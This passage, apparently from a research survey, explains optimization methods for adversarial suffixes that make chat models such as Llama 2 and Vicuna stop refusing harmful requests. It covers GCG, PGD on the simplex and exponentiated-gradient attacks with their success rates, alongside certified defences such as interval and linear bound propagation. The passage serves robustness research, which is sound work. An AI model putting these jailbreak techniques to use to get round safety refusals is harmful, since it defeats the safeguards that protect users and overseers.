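Neighbouring versions of the model differ very little, so a suffix that works on one should nearly work on the next. Each search starts close to a solution, and random swaps may be enough to reach it.

The method can get past an obstacle that stops greedy search. In the earlier two-position example, either change alone lowered the loss from 0 to −1, but both together raised it to 3. Suppose that at some intermediate weights the loss is 1 with no change, 1.5 with either one alone and 3 with both. Greedy search then makes both changes, one after the other. When the weights return to their original values, both changes remain and the loss is 3.

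In practice, Wang and colleagues trained the model once for all their test requests, adjusted only a small add-on to its weights, and used binary search to skip through the saved versions. After 1,000 search steps, the method succeeded on 99.5% of requests with Llama 2 and 76.5% with Llama 3. GCG succeeded on 63.5% and 59%, and the same random search without the path of altered models succeeded on only 37.5% and 47%. The last comparison is the most informative because the two methods differ only in the use of the path.

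Following the path is not guaranteed to produce a good text, because the best texts for one version of the model may stop working on the next, with no good text nearby. When Wang and colleagues trained on a different set of examples, the versions closest to the original model were consistently the hardest to attack. The method also needs a training run before the search begins. The added compute is modest when many requests share the run, but adversarial training continually changes the model and might need a new path after each change.

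### Why a weak ranking can still help

A method that applied the best-scored swap without checking it would fail with agreement this low. GCG uses the score only to choose which swaps to evaluate, so it just needs a shortlist in which good swaps are somewhat more common than among the other swaps.

Suppose 1% of the shortlisted swaps would improve the text, compared with 0.2% of all swaps. A batch of 512 from the shortlist contains at least one improvement with probability 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4%. A batch of 512 from the whole vocabulary contains one only 64% of the time. If 10% of all swaps were improvements, as might happen early in a search, either batch would almost certainly contain one. A weak ranking should therefore matter most late in the search, when improvements are rare, or when the batch is small.

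With 64 evaluations per step, Li and colleagues' better ranking and sampling lowered the final loss on Llama 2 from 0.350 to 0.268. With 512 per step, they lowered it only from 0.247 to 0.244, so the larger batch made up for nearly all of the plain gradient score's weakness. In practice, the better method gets close to the same loss with an eighth of the evaluations.

Wang and colleagues' own comparison also suggests that the gradient helps more than their overlap measure implies. Their random search works like GCG but proposes random tokens, and after 1,000 steps GCG's success rate was 26 percentage points higher on Llama 2 and 12 points higher on Llama 3. They object that a step with a gradient took 85% longer. At that rate, 500 steps of GCG take as long as about 925 random ones. After 500 steps on Llama 2, GCG had succeeded on 53.5% of requests, still well above the 37.5% that random search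 reached after 1,000. On Llama 3 the advantage disappeared, with GCG at 44.5% and random search at 47%. The extra time depends on the set-up. Counted in operations, a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, which is less than 1% of a step that evaluates 512 candidates.

If GCG finds good swaps mainly through exact evaluation, a rough substitute for the gradient should do nearly as well as the real one. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) by removing the backward pass. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the model's internal vectors partway through a forward pass, and used the prediction to propose swaps. They kept the rest of GCG the same, including the exact evaluation of each candidate.

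On three models and two sets of requests, predicted gradients gave success rates similar to those with true gradients and let the search process 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, the success rate on one set was 49.4% with true gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. Predicted gradients worked much less well in attacks that move embeddings freely without checking candidates. On the same model, the success rate of a ten-step embedding attack fell from 72.1% with true gradients to 18.7% with predicted ones. Errors add up when each step relies directly on the gradient, whereas GCG can discard bad proposals.

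The experiment lacks a control search that proposes random swaps and evaluates them exactly. Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline appends a single random suffix and does no search, so its poor results don't show how much the predicted gradient adds to exact evaluation. Judging by Wang and colleagues' figures, this contribution seems to vary considerably between models. A speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times implies that computing the gradient took between a third and two thirds of the original running time, so the speed-up would probably be smaller with large candidate batches. The regression is also fitted to one model and one kind of request. It would gradually go out of date during adversarial training, where the weights change at every step, and would need refitting.

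Exact evaluation can reject a bad swap, but it cannot find a good one that is missing from the gradient-based shortlist. The punctuation marks that Cardoso and colleagues found at the bottom of the ranking would rarely reach GCG's shortlist, however many candidates it evaluated. A larger batch would also miss two changes that only work together, because every candidate differs from the current text at a single position.

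## Enclosing the allowed words in a convex set

The searches described so far give only lower bounds on the worst-case loss. To cover every allowed text at once, one can replace the list of words at each position with a convex set that contains all their embeddings. Gradient ascent can move freely inside such a set, and a proven upper bound on the loss over the whole set also holds for every allowed text, so it serves as a certificate. However, the loss may be higher between the words than at any of them, as it is at the midpoint of o and p.

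### Hulls, boxes, zonotopes and balls

The smallest convex set that contains the allowed embeddings is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In the three-token example, the hull of o = (0, 0), p = (2, 0) and q = (0, 2) is a triangle. A search can work with the weights directly, without constructing the hull. Describing the hull by its faces is harder, and Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call computing a precise hull infeasible in many dimensions and use simpler shapes.

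The usual choice is an axis-aligned box, with one interval per coordinate that runs from the smallest value among the allowed words' vectors to the largest. For nine words with 300 coordinates each, finding the box takes one pass through 2,700 numbers. But the box doesn't capture how the coordinates vary together. Nine points span at most eight dimensions, so their convex hull has zero volume in the 300-dimensional space, while the box generally extends in all 300 dimensions.

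A zonotope contains every point reachable from a centre by adding any multiple between −1 and 1 of each of several fixed vectors. A box is a zonotope whose vectors follow the axes. Tilting the vectors can fit the allowed words more closely, which is why Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes, but the vectors then have to be chosen and stored. A ball around the original word is the simplest set to construct, since it requires only the distance to the farthest alternative.

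In the three-token example, the sets give these maxima:

| Set | Highest loss | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The three tokens | 0 | o |
| Convex hull | 1.01 | (0.93, 1.07) |
| Tilted rectangle with corners p, q, (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.01 | (0.93, 1.07) |
| Ball of radius 2 around o | 1.64 | (1.22, 1.58) |
| Box | 2.5 | (2, 2) |

The maximum over the hull lies on the line from p to q, where y = 2 − x and the loss is 3.25x − 1.75x² − 0.5. The loss peaks at x = 13/14, a mixture of 46% p and 54% q, although both tokens have a negative loss. The box adds the corner (2, 2), which combines p's first coordinate with q's second. The tilted rectangle has the same area as the box, but its extra area lies where the loss is low, so a set's volume alone doesn't determine how much it overstates the maximum.

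On the hull, the relaxation gap (the relaxed maximum minus the true one) comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. If the loss were linear in the embedding, its value at a weighted average of tokens would be the weighted average of their losses, which cannot exceed the highest of them. With only the linear part of the example's loss, x − 0.25y, the hull's maximum would be 2, which is the loss at p. The box can have a gap even with a linear loss. For example, x + y equals 2 at p and q but 4 at (2, 2), which is also in the box.

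Casadio and colleagues enclose whole sentences instead of single words. They embed a sentence and several rewrites as single vectors, put a box around them, and try to prove that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in the box correspond to real sentences, which they call the embedding gap. Smaller boxes are easier to certify but contain fewer unseen sentences. A box can also contain a sentence from another class. For example, a box around questions like "are you a robot?" might include "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", and the proof would then guarantee a wrong answer. With word lists, the certificate covers every combination of listed words by construction, so its relevance depends only on the lists.

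### Several positions and a limit on changes

If the attacker chooses each word independently, the hull of all allowed texts is the product of the hulls at the separate positions, meaning that each position may take any point of its own hull, whatever the others do. Any such combination of points is a weighted average of allowed texts, because if we draw a word at random at each position, using the weights of the point there as probabilities, the resulting texts average to that combination. A 20-word text with nine choices per word therefore needs only 180 weights to describe the hull of about 10¹⁹ texts.

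If the loss is linear in each position's embedding while the others stay fixed, the search over the hull has the same maximum as the discrete search, even when positions interact. From any point in the hull, we can move one position at a time to its best word without lowering the loss, and end at an actual text. The search over the hull is still just as hard as the discrete search.

The product of the hulls at each position is too large when the attacker may change only k words. Suppose a text has two positions, each with one alternative word, where 0 stands for the original word and 1 for the replacement. If only one change is allowed, the possible texts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is a triangle. The product of the two hulls is a square that also contains (1, 1), the text with both changes. The correct hull also requires the weights on replacement words to add up to at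 most k over the whole text.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, handle the limit differently, by taking the convex hull of the original text and all texts with one change and stretching it away from the original by a factor of k. The stretched set contains every text with k changes, because each is the average of k stretched corners. This keeps the number of corners small, but the set also contains points where one word has moved k times as far as its replacement, such as (2, 0) in the two-position example with k = 2.

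For a linear function, the limit needs no enclosing set. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, first bound the model's output by a linear function of the embeddings, in a way explained below. Each word then makes its own contribution to the bound, and a dynamic program finds the highest total with at most k replacements. Let G(i, j) be the highest total for the first i words when j of them have changed:

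```
G(i, j) = the larger of   G(i−1, j)   + contribution of original word i
                    and   G(i−1, j−1) + contribution of the best replacement for word i
```

For example, suppose three original words contribute 0, 0.2 and 0.1, their best replacements contribute 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, and k is 2. After two words, the best totals are 0.2 with no change, 0.9 with one and 1.4 with two. At the third word, keeping the original after two changes gives 1.5, and replacing it after one change gives 1.2. The answer is 1.5, compared with 1.7 if all three words could change. Sorting the positions by the gain from their best replacement, then adding the top k positive gains to the original total, would give the same result.

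### Searching and sampling the hull

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses the hull for the inner maximization of adversarial training. Its method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), gives each allowed word at a position an unrestricted score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Because the weights are always positive and sum to 1, ASCC can produce the training input with ten steps of gradient ascent on the scores, staying inside the hull without projection.

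A search over the hull tends to end at mixtures that match no word, like the one of p and q. Dong and colleagues therefore penalize the loss by subtracting a constant α times the average entropy of the weights. Entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and highest when all words share it equally, so the penalty favours sparse weights. In the three-token example, the worst mixture has an entropy of 0.69. With α = 1.5, the penalty lowers its value from 1.01 to about −0.03, and the highest value is again at o, the true worst case.

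The penalty can also stop a search too early. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as the weights leave a single token, so for any positive α every token becomes a local maximum, even p with its loss of −1. The experiments are consistent with such a trade-off. Dong and colleagues trained a convolutional network on film reviews and attacked it with the Genetic Attack and with PWWS, a greedy attack that ranks words by importance:

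| α | Accuracy without attack | Under the Genetic Attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% |

They chose α = 10. They attribute the decline at α = 15 to the search concentrating on sparsity and missing strong perturbations, although accuracy under PWWS was still rising at that value.

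With α = 10, a recurrent network trained with ASCC had 79.0% accuracy under the Genetic Attack, compared with 64.7% after training with boxes and 20.1% with balls. The comparison with boxes doesn't isolate the effect of the set's shape, because the training methods also differed. The box method minimized a proven upper bound, while ASCC trained on points found by gradient ascent.

ASCC also updates the embedding of every word in a mixture, in proportion to the word's weight. Dong and colleagues froze the resulting word vectors and trained a new recurrent network on them normally. It reached 73.4% accuracy under the Genetic Attack, compared with 7.9% for standard vectors. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from the positions of the word vectors, presumably because training moves synonyms closer together and shrinks their hull.

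Giving all synonyms the same vector would shrink each hull to a point and remove the gap, but synonyms form chains, so even words with opposite meanings can end up with the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues introduced Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020). It samples points in the hull at random, drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters control how mixed they are. Parameters near 0 put nearly all the weight on one word, and very large, equal parameters give nearly the plain average of all the words. In the three-token example, setting all three parameters to 1 spreads the samples evenly over the triangle, and their average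 loss is 0.33, which is higher than the loss of any actual token. With parameters near 0, the average loss approaches −0.5, the mean over the three tokens.

Training also covers synonyms of synonyms, because the attacker may already have changed the text that the model receives at test time. The sampling is then centred on the replacement word, whose synonyms differ from those of the original. Zhou and colleagues give these second-order neighbours less than half the expected weight of direct ones, to limit the drop in accuracy on unaltered text. From each random point, they follow the gradient to points inside the hull with higher loss and train on every point along the way. At test time, they average the model's predictions over several samples. Dong and colleagues object that the gradient steps can undo the sparsity of the initial sample, so ASCC applies its penalty throughout the search.

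### Passing intervals through a network

Neither ASCC nor Dirichlet sampling proves anything about the points it doesn't visit. Interval bound propagation does, by computing a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network, one layer after another. It usually starts from the box around the allowed words:

1. **Weighted sums.** The highest possible value takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. The lowest value does the reverse.
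2. **Activation functions that never decrease.** The ends of the input interval become the ends of the output interval.
3. **Products.** The limits are the largest and smallest of the four products of the inputs' limits.
4. **Softmax.** A word's attention weight is highest when its own score is at the upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

After a first layer of weighted sums, the limits on each output are exact for the box. Huang and colleagues instead compute exact limits for the hull by evaluating the layer at every corner. The limits first become loose at the next layer, because the intervals don't record which values can occur together.

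Suppose the first layer computes x + y and x − y. Over the triangle with corners o, p and q, the exact intervals for these outputs are [0, 2] and [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds the two outputs, the result is 2x, which lies between 0 and 4. Adding the intervals instead gives [−2, 4], because this combines the lowest value of x + y with the lowest value of x − y, and no point of the triangle has both. Each further layer can add errors of this kind.

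Evaluating the example's loss term by term over the box gives upper bounds of 4 for xy, 2 for x, and 0 for each of the two negative terms. These add up to a certificate of 6, while the true maximum is 0. Mixing tokens in the hull accounts for 1.01 of the gap, and the additional points in the box account for another 1.49. The remaining 3.5 comes from propagation, which lets x be 2 in one term and 0 in another.

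For film reviews, Jia and colleagues compared interval certificates with the Genetic Attack on 1,000 test texts. A model's true accuracy in the worst case lies between the two figures:

| Training of the convolutional network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random substitutions added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Minimizing the interval bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |

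For the network trained with random substitutions, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The interval bound became informative only when training minimized it, which pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight. Training this way reduced ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. Computing all 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

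Part of the improvement came from the input set. Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the fixed word vectors and the box, so that training could rotate and reshape the vectors to fit a box well. Without this layer, or with the box placed before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set. Huang and colleagues found that counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together, increased the number of texts certified for a normally trained model by up to 33.2%.

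Huang and colleagues also measured the true worst case by exhaustive search. They allowed up to three typing errors in single-sentence film reviews, each replacing a character with a neighbouring key, which gave at most about 1.4 million variants per sentence. A network trained against HotFlip kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but only 25.8% when they tried every variant, so HotFlip had missed a successful attack on about half the sentences. The network trained on interval bounds scored 73.1% on both tests, but lost about six points of ordinary accuracy.

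### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the information that intervals discard. For each number inside the network, it computes two linear functions of the input, one as an upper bound and one as a lower bound. Weighted sums of linear functions are linear, so x + y and x − y add up to exactly 2x. The method approximates only the nonlinear operations, replacing each with linear bounds that hold over the range of its inputs.

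In the three-token example, xy is at most 1.125x + 0.875y as long as both coordinates lie between 0 and 2, and −0.75x² is at most 0.75 − 1.5x everywhere. Substituting both into the loss gives

L(x, y) ≤ 0.75 + 0.625x + 0.625y.

At the corner (2, 2) this bound is 3.25, but we only need it at the allowed tokens, where it is 0.75, 2 and 2. The certificate is therefore 2, compared with 6 from intervals. It is lower than the true maximum over the box, 2.5, because the last step evaluates the bound only at the allowed tokens. The dynamic program of Xu and colleagues uses the same step for longer texts.

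They tested linear bounds on single-sentence film reviews with up to six synonym replacements. A small transformer with ordinary training had an accuracy of 82.0%. Intervals certified 0.6% of the test sentences, and their best linear method certified 38.7%. With only one replacement allowed, the linear method certified 65.0% and intervals still certified 0.6%. The linear methods certified none of the sentences for an ordinarily trained recurrent network. Certified training again removed most of the difference between the methods. Transformers trained on pure interval bounds reached 76.6% certified accuracy with up to six replacements, and those trained with linear bounds in the last stage reached 77.4%.

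Linear bounds still treat each nonlinear operation separately. On the unit disc, for instance, x² + y² is at most 1, but a method that bounds x² and y² separately must allow each to reach 1, so its bound is 2. Ataei proves that any method that replaces operations one at a time has this problem with second-order terms. Its bound on them is the sum of the operations' separate maxima, whereas the true value is the maximum of their sum. Choosing better slopes for the linear functions doesn't help in a single layer of operations. For the variance that GPT-2 small computes when it normalizes a 768-dimensional vector, the bound is too large by a factor of 767.

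Ataei measured such errors on a trained model by comparing certificates with exact worst cases, which can be computed for an attention head with a fixed query. Every other token's vector could move anywhere in a small ball. The exact method and the certificates used the same balls, so the input set contributed nothing to the gaps between them. One certificate bounds the attention weights separately from the values they multiply. Its median gap was 17% of the output's possible range when the radius was 0.2% of a vector's length, and 21.5% at ten times that radius. Shrinking the radius barely reduces the gap because the certificate pairs a token's most favourable value with its most favourable attention weight, and perhaps no input has both.

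Another certificate adds variables for the products of weights and token changes, and constrains them jointly. Its median gap was 0.4% at the smaller radius and 4.8% at the larger. On every head it was tighter than CROWN, a standard form of linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But it needs far more computation. When the query could also vary, a single head took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens in view and 382 seconds with 13.

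### Intervals over long texts

A recurrent model repeats the same kind of step at every token, so an error in an interval could multiply over a long text. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that whether it does depends on how a step changes the model's state, the fixed-size list of numbers that carries information from one token to the next.

In some models, such as Mamba, a step multiplies each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds something new. The ends of an interval then map to the ends of the next one, so if the intervals for the factors and additions are given, repeating the step does not itself loosen the bounds. In other models, a step also rotates the state. One of Xie and Alanwar's examples rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. Enclosing the tilted square requires a larger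 upright box, so the box grows by 20% at each step, or by a factor of about 9,000 over 50 steps, while the true set of states stays bounded.

They measured looseness on small two-layer models by dividing the drop in safety margin under the interval bound by the drop predicted from the gradient. For very small boxes, the gradient gives the exact worst case, so the ratio measures only the propagation error, and a ratio of 1 means there is none. For ten ordinarily trained models without rotation, the median ratio ranged from 508 to 178,000. Increasing the preceding text from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed it by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06, so nearly all the looseness arose within the steps. After certified training, the ratio was between 1.65 and 2.01. In models with rotation, it was about 10⁶⁵ even without preceding text. Using discs, which don't grow when rotated, reduced it to about 5,000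 for the same weights.

More flexible sets helped in some other cases. For a change to the last token before a Mamba model's prediction, zonotopes certified a radius 110 times as large as boxes did. When the changed token was 512 tokens before the prediction, the radius was still 30 times as large, but across the models tested a zonotope bound at that distance took 34 to 110 times as long to compute as a box bound. In gated recurrent networks, where the state also determines how much of it is carried forward, boxes certified nothing at distances of 128 tokens or more. Zonotopes still kept a tenth of their initial radius on most texts at 128 tokens in one such architecture and at 512 in another.

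With boxes around actual synonym sets, no texts could be certified for the ordinarily trained models. Attacks showed only that their true worst-case accuracy was somewhere between 0% and about 50%. Xie and Alanwar then trained a model without rotation on a bound that covers a fixed passage repeated any number of times before the review, with synonym substitutions allowed in every copy. It reached 83.7% ordinary accuracy and 72.2% certified accuracy. When the preceding text could instead be any sequence drawn from just eight different tokens, the same approach certified no reviews, because the box had to cover all eight tokens at every position.

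## Mixing tokens with probability weights

The sets in the previous section enclose short lists of words. Free-suffix search has no such lists, but the same approach works with one weight for every token in the vocabulary. Each one-hot row becomes a vector of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex, whose corners are the one-hot vectors. Multiplying a row by the embedding matrix gives a soft token, which is the weighted average of the token embeddings. The model can process it like any other embedding. A 20-token suffix with the Llama 3 vocabulary has about 2.6 million weights to adjust.

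The loss depends on the weights only through this average. Many mixtures have the same average because a row has far more weights than an embedding has coordinates. If the running example had a fourth token at (1, 0), that token would have the same loss as an equal mixture of o and p. Nothing in the loss favours single tokens, so practical methods add something that pushes the weights towards the corners.

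### Expected loss and loss at the average

The weights can serve as probabilities or as mixing proportions, and the two uses lead to different objectives. As probabilities, they define a random text, with one token drawn independently at each position, and the objective is the expected loss over such texts. As mixing proportions, they define one soft text, and the objective is the model's loss on it:

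```
expected loss        =  sum over all texts s of  P(s) × Loss(s)
loss at the average  =  Loss(the text of averaged embeddings)
```

In the three-token example, the worst mixture in the hull puts weight 0.464 on p and 0.536 on q. The loss at their weighted average is 1.01, but the expected loss of a token drawn with these weights is 0.464 × (−1) + 0.536 × (−0.5) = −0.73. No token drawn this way has a loss above −0.5.

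Writing the loss in terms of the weights shows where the difference comes from. If p has weight a and q has weight b, the average embedding is (2a, 2b), and the loss there is

2a − 0.5b − 3a² + 4ab.

In a random draw, the token at a position either is p or isn't, so a² becomes a. The token can't be both p and q, so ab becomes 0. The expected loss is therefore 2a − 0.5b − 3a = −a − 0.5b. The two objectives differ only because the loss combines weights from the same position nonlinearly. Products of weights from different positions cause no difference because the draws are independent.

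Some problems have no same-position terms. *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment* (2026) assigns identifiers to the cells of a mobile network using a quadratic objective. Every product in that objective involves two different rows, so the relaxed value equals the expected value. A transformer does have same-position terms, because its activation functions and normalization steps act nonlinearly on each position's own vector.

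### No relaxation gap, but no easy search

The expected loss is linear in each row when the others are fixed. By the earlier argument, its maximum lies at an actual token sequence, so the relaxation gap is zero. *A Faster Method for Tracking and Scoring Videos Corresponding to Sentences* (2014) proves the same result for a video analysis problem in which each variable has a distribution over labels. *Multinoulli Extension* (2026) calls an objective of this type "lossless" and uses it to choose items from separate groups, much as an attacker chooses one token per position.

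The earlier example of two changes that only work together shows what this objective can and can't do. The loss was 0 with no change, −1 with either change alone and 3 with both. If the first change has probability a and the second has probability b, the expected loss is 5ab − a − b. With both probabilities at 0.5, it is 0.25. To round this mixture, *Congruence Decomposition* would fix one position at a time and compare the expected values that remain:

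1. Without the first change, the expected loss is −0.5. With it, the expected loss is 1, so make the change.
2. Without the second change, the loss is now −1. With it, the loss is 3, so make that change too.

At each step, the better option is at least as good as the average of the options, so the resulting text can't be worse than the mixture. In this example, the result is the best text, which greedy search from the original text would miss.

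Gradient ascent on the same function can still fail. Raising a increases the expected loss only if b is above 0.2, and raising b increases it only if a is above 0.2. A search that starts with both probabilities at 0.3 reaches the winning pair, but one that starts with both at 0.1 returns to the original text.

The expected loss is also hard to estimate. For a 20-token suffix, it is a sum over about 10¹⁰² texts, so a program has to estimate it from samples. The derivative with respect to a token's weight at one position is the expected loss when that token is at that position, and a batch of 512 sampled texts contains at most 512 different tokens at any position, or 0.4% of the Llama 3 vocabulary. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) avoids learning millions of separate weights by using reinforcement learning to train a network that reads the original text and outputs a distribution over replacement tokens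 for each position. What the network learns from one token can then affect the probabilities of others, though the rewards still come from texts sampled from these distributions.

One forward and one backward pass give the exact loss at the average and all 2.6 million derivatives, without sampling. At a corner, this gradient is the one GCG uses to rank token swaps, but here the search can take small steps and recompute the gradient as it moves. In the three-token example, small steps from o towards p raise the loss to 0.33, and the search then turns towards q. It ends at the mixture where the loss is 1.01, which solves the relaxed problem, but the maximum over actual tokens is 0.

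*Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (2022) gives a condition under which this can't happen. Restated for maximization and yes-or-no choices, the condition is that the relaxed objective is convex in each entry, so its value at a mixture never exceeds the corresponding average of its values at the two ends. Rounding the entries one after another then never lowers the objective. The paper builds its neural networks to have this property. Language models don't have it in general, and in the example the loss between p and q rises above the corresponding average of its values at p and q.

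### Projecting onto the simplex

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, adapted the standard image attack to these weights in February 2024. Like most work on suffixes, they minimize the loss, so in their results a lower loss means a stronger attack. Each step of their method, PGD, does the following:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to all the weights and move them a small distance in the direction that improves the objective.
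2. Project each row back onto the simplex.
3. If a row is still too evenly mixed, push it towards fewer tokens.
4. Take the heaviest token at each position, compute the exact loss of that text, and store the text if it is the best so far.

The projection in step 2 finds the closest point of the simplex in ordinary Euclidean distance. It subtracts the same number from every weight and replaces negative results with 0, choosing the number so that the weights sum to 1. For example, a gradient step might produce (0.9, 0.5, −0.2). Subtracting 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.3, −0.4), and clipping gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). To find the number, the program sorts the weights and works out how many will stay positive. Here two do, and they sum to 1.4, so each has to lose half of the excess 0.4. (The printed pseudocode lacks a pair of brackets in this calculation and, taken literally, would return (1.2, 0.8, 0.1).)

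This projection sets every weight below the subtracted amount to exactly 0, which removes many tokens from the mixture. On one example request, Geisler and colleagues found that the number of tokens with a positive weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. But ten choices at each of 20 positions still allow 10²⁰ texts, and a mixture of ten tokens can have a much lower loss than any one of them.

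The method also relaxes the length of the suffix. Each position gets a number between 0 and 1 that scales the attention it receives from other positions. At 0 the token has no effect, so the search can remove or insert tokens gradually.

### Limiting the entropy

For step 3, Geisler and colleagues measure how mixed a row is by its Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 1 − 1/k for an equal mixture of k tokens. Among the rows with k positive weights, those with a given Gini index lie on a sphere around the equal mixture. If a row is inside the sphere for the desired index, the method moves it straight outwards to the surface.

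The row (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a Gini index of 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. Suppose the limit is 0.32. The sphere's centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and its radius is 1.5 times the row's distance from that centre. Moving the row outwards by that factor gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), which has an index of 0.32.

With three or more tokens, the outward move can make a weight negative, and the method must then project onto the simplex again. For example, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0), whose index of 0.5 is still over the limit. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that a single application doesn't guarantee the requested entropy, but they expect repeated steps to reach it.

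The printed pseudocode also seems to have the comparison in this step reversed. It leaves rows inside the sphere unchanged and pulls those outside inwards. That would enforce a minimum amount of mixing, the opposite of the stated purpose.

A tighter limit reduces the relaxation gap. In the three-token example, the best mixtures under different limits are:

| Limit on the Gini index | Highest loss at the average | Weights | Exact loss of the heaviest token |
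|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 46% p, 54% q | −0.5 (q) |
| 0.32 | 0.52 | 20% p, 80% q | −0.5 (q) |
| 0.18 | 0.17 | 90% o, 10% p | 0 (o) |
| 0 | 0 | 100% o | 0 (o) |

The gap shrinks steadily, but the heaviest token changes abruptly from q to o. A search that tightens the limit gradually would probably miss this change. Once the limit is below 0.5, every allowed row has one token with more than half the weight, and no continuous path leads from one majority token to another, so a search that has settled near q stays there. Tightening the limit therefore brings back the discrete problem the relaxation was meant to avoid. Geisler and colleagues vary the strength of the entropy projection in cycles and return to the best text found so far when progress stops, which presumably gives the search more chances to change tokens.

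The experiments support PGD as a whole better than the entropy limit. They used 100 requests that a model should refuse, and an attack succeeded if its final text, made of actual tokens, kept the model from refusing. On Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests within 60 seconds per request and GCG on 83%. An earlier relaxation that feeds the model random soft samples succeeded on 40%. PGD's times are averages over 25 requests processed in parallel, so part of its speed comes from efficient use of the hardware.

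When they removed parts of the method, the average loss changed little. It was 0.092 with neither variable length nor the entropy projection, 0.085 with variable length alone and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, so the entropy projection may have contributed nothing. They attribute most of the improvement over the earlier relaxation to working directly on the simplex. They also note that the search can take many steps to find a better discrete prompt, and that good discrete prompts seem much harder to find than good relaxed ones.

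### Multiplying the weights

Exponentiated gradient descent stays on the simplex without a Euclidean projection. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, applied this 1990s method to suffix search in May 2025. Written for maximization, the update multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its derivative, then divides the row by its sum:

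```
new weight of v  =  (old weight of v) × exp(η × derivative for v) / (sum of these products)
```

Here η is the step size. The factors are always positive, so no weight can become negative. Dividing by the sum is a kind of projection that finds the closest valid row under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions, instead of Euclidean distance.

One step on the running example shows how the two updates differ. Start with equal weights on o, p and q, where the loss at the average is 0.61 and the three derivatives are 0, 1.33 and 0.83. With a step size of 0.5:

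| Method | o | p | q | Loss at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Euclidean projection | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.83 |
| Multiplicative update | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The Euclidean projection sets the weight of o to zero at once, whereas the multiplicative update only reduces it. Multiplicative updates never turn a positive weight into an exact zero, so reaching a corner requires another step.

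Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss. The first is the negative logarithm of the largest weight in each row, which penalizes mixtures when the search minimizes the total. The second subtracts the entropy, which rewards mixtures. An extended version, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, August 2025), describes the entropy term in one place as smoothing the weights and in another as making them sparser. Both terms have the same coefficient, and a distribution's entropy is never smaller than the negative logarithm of its largest probability, so the two terms as printed never penalize a mixture more than a single token.

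Their measurements nevertheless show sparser rows. Over 50 requests, the average largest weight at each position rose markedly when they included the two terms. The formula alone gives no reason to expect this, so the program may differ from it.

They also prove that the basic update converges if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. The theorem guarantees only that the relaxed search stops at some point, which could be a mixture like the one of p and q. It also doesn't cover the version they ran, which rescales the gradient with Adam, a standard optimizer.

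Like PGD, their method picks the tokens with the largest weights after every step and returns the best text found this way. In tests on 200 requests per model, two automatic judges rated Llama 2's responses as compliant in 20.5% of cases with this method, 13.5% with GCG and 8.5% with PGD. For Falcon, another 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.5%, 47.5% and 25%. All methods ran for the same number of steps, although a GCG step takes far longer.

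The weak results for PGD are hard to interpret. Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code wasn't public, and they report that the error from relaxation stayed large despite the entropy projection. If they followed the printed pseudocode, with its reversed comparison, their version placed no upper limit on the entropy.

### Tightening sparsity as the loss falls

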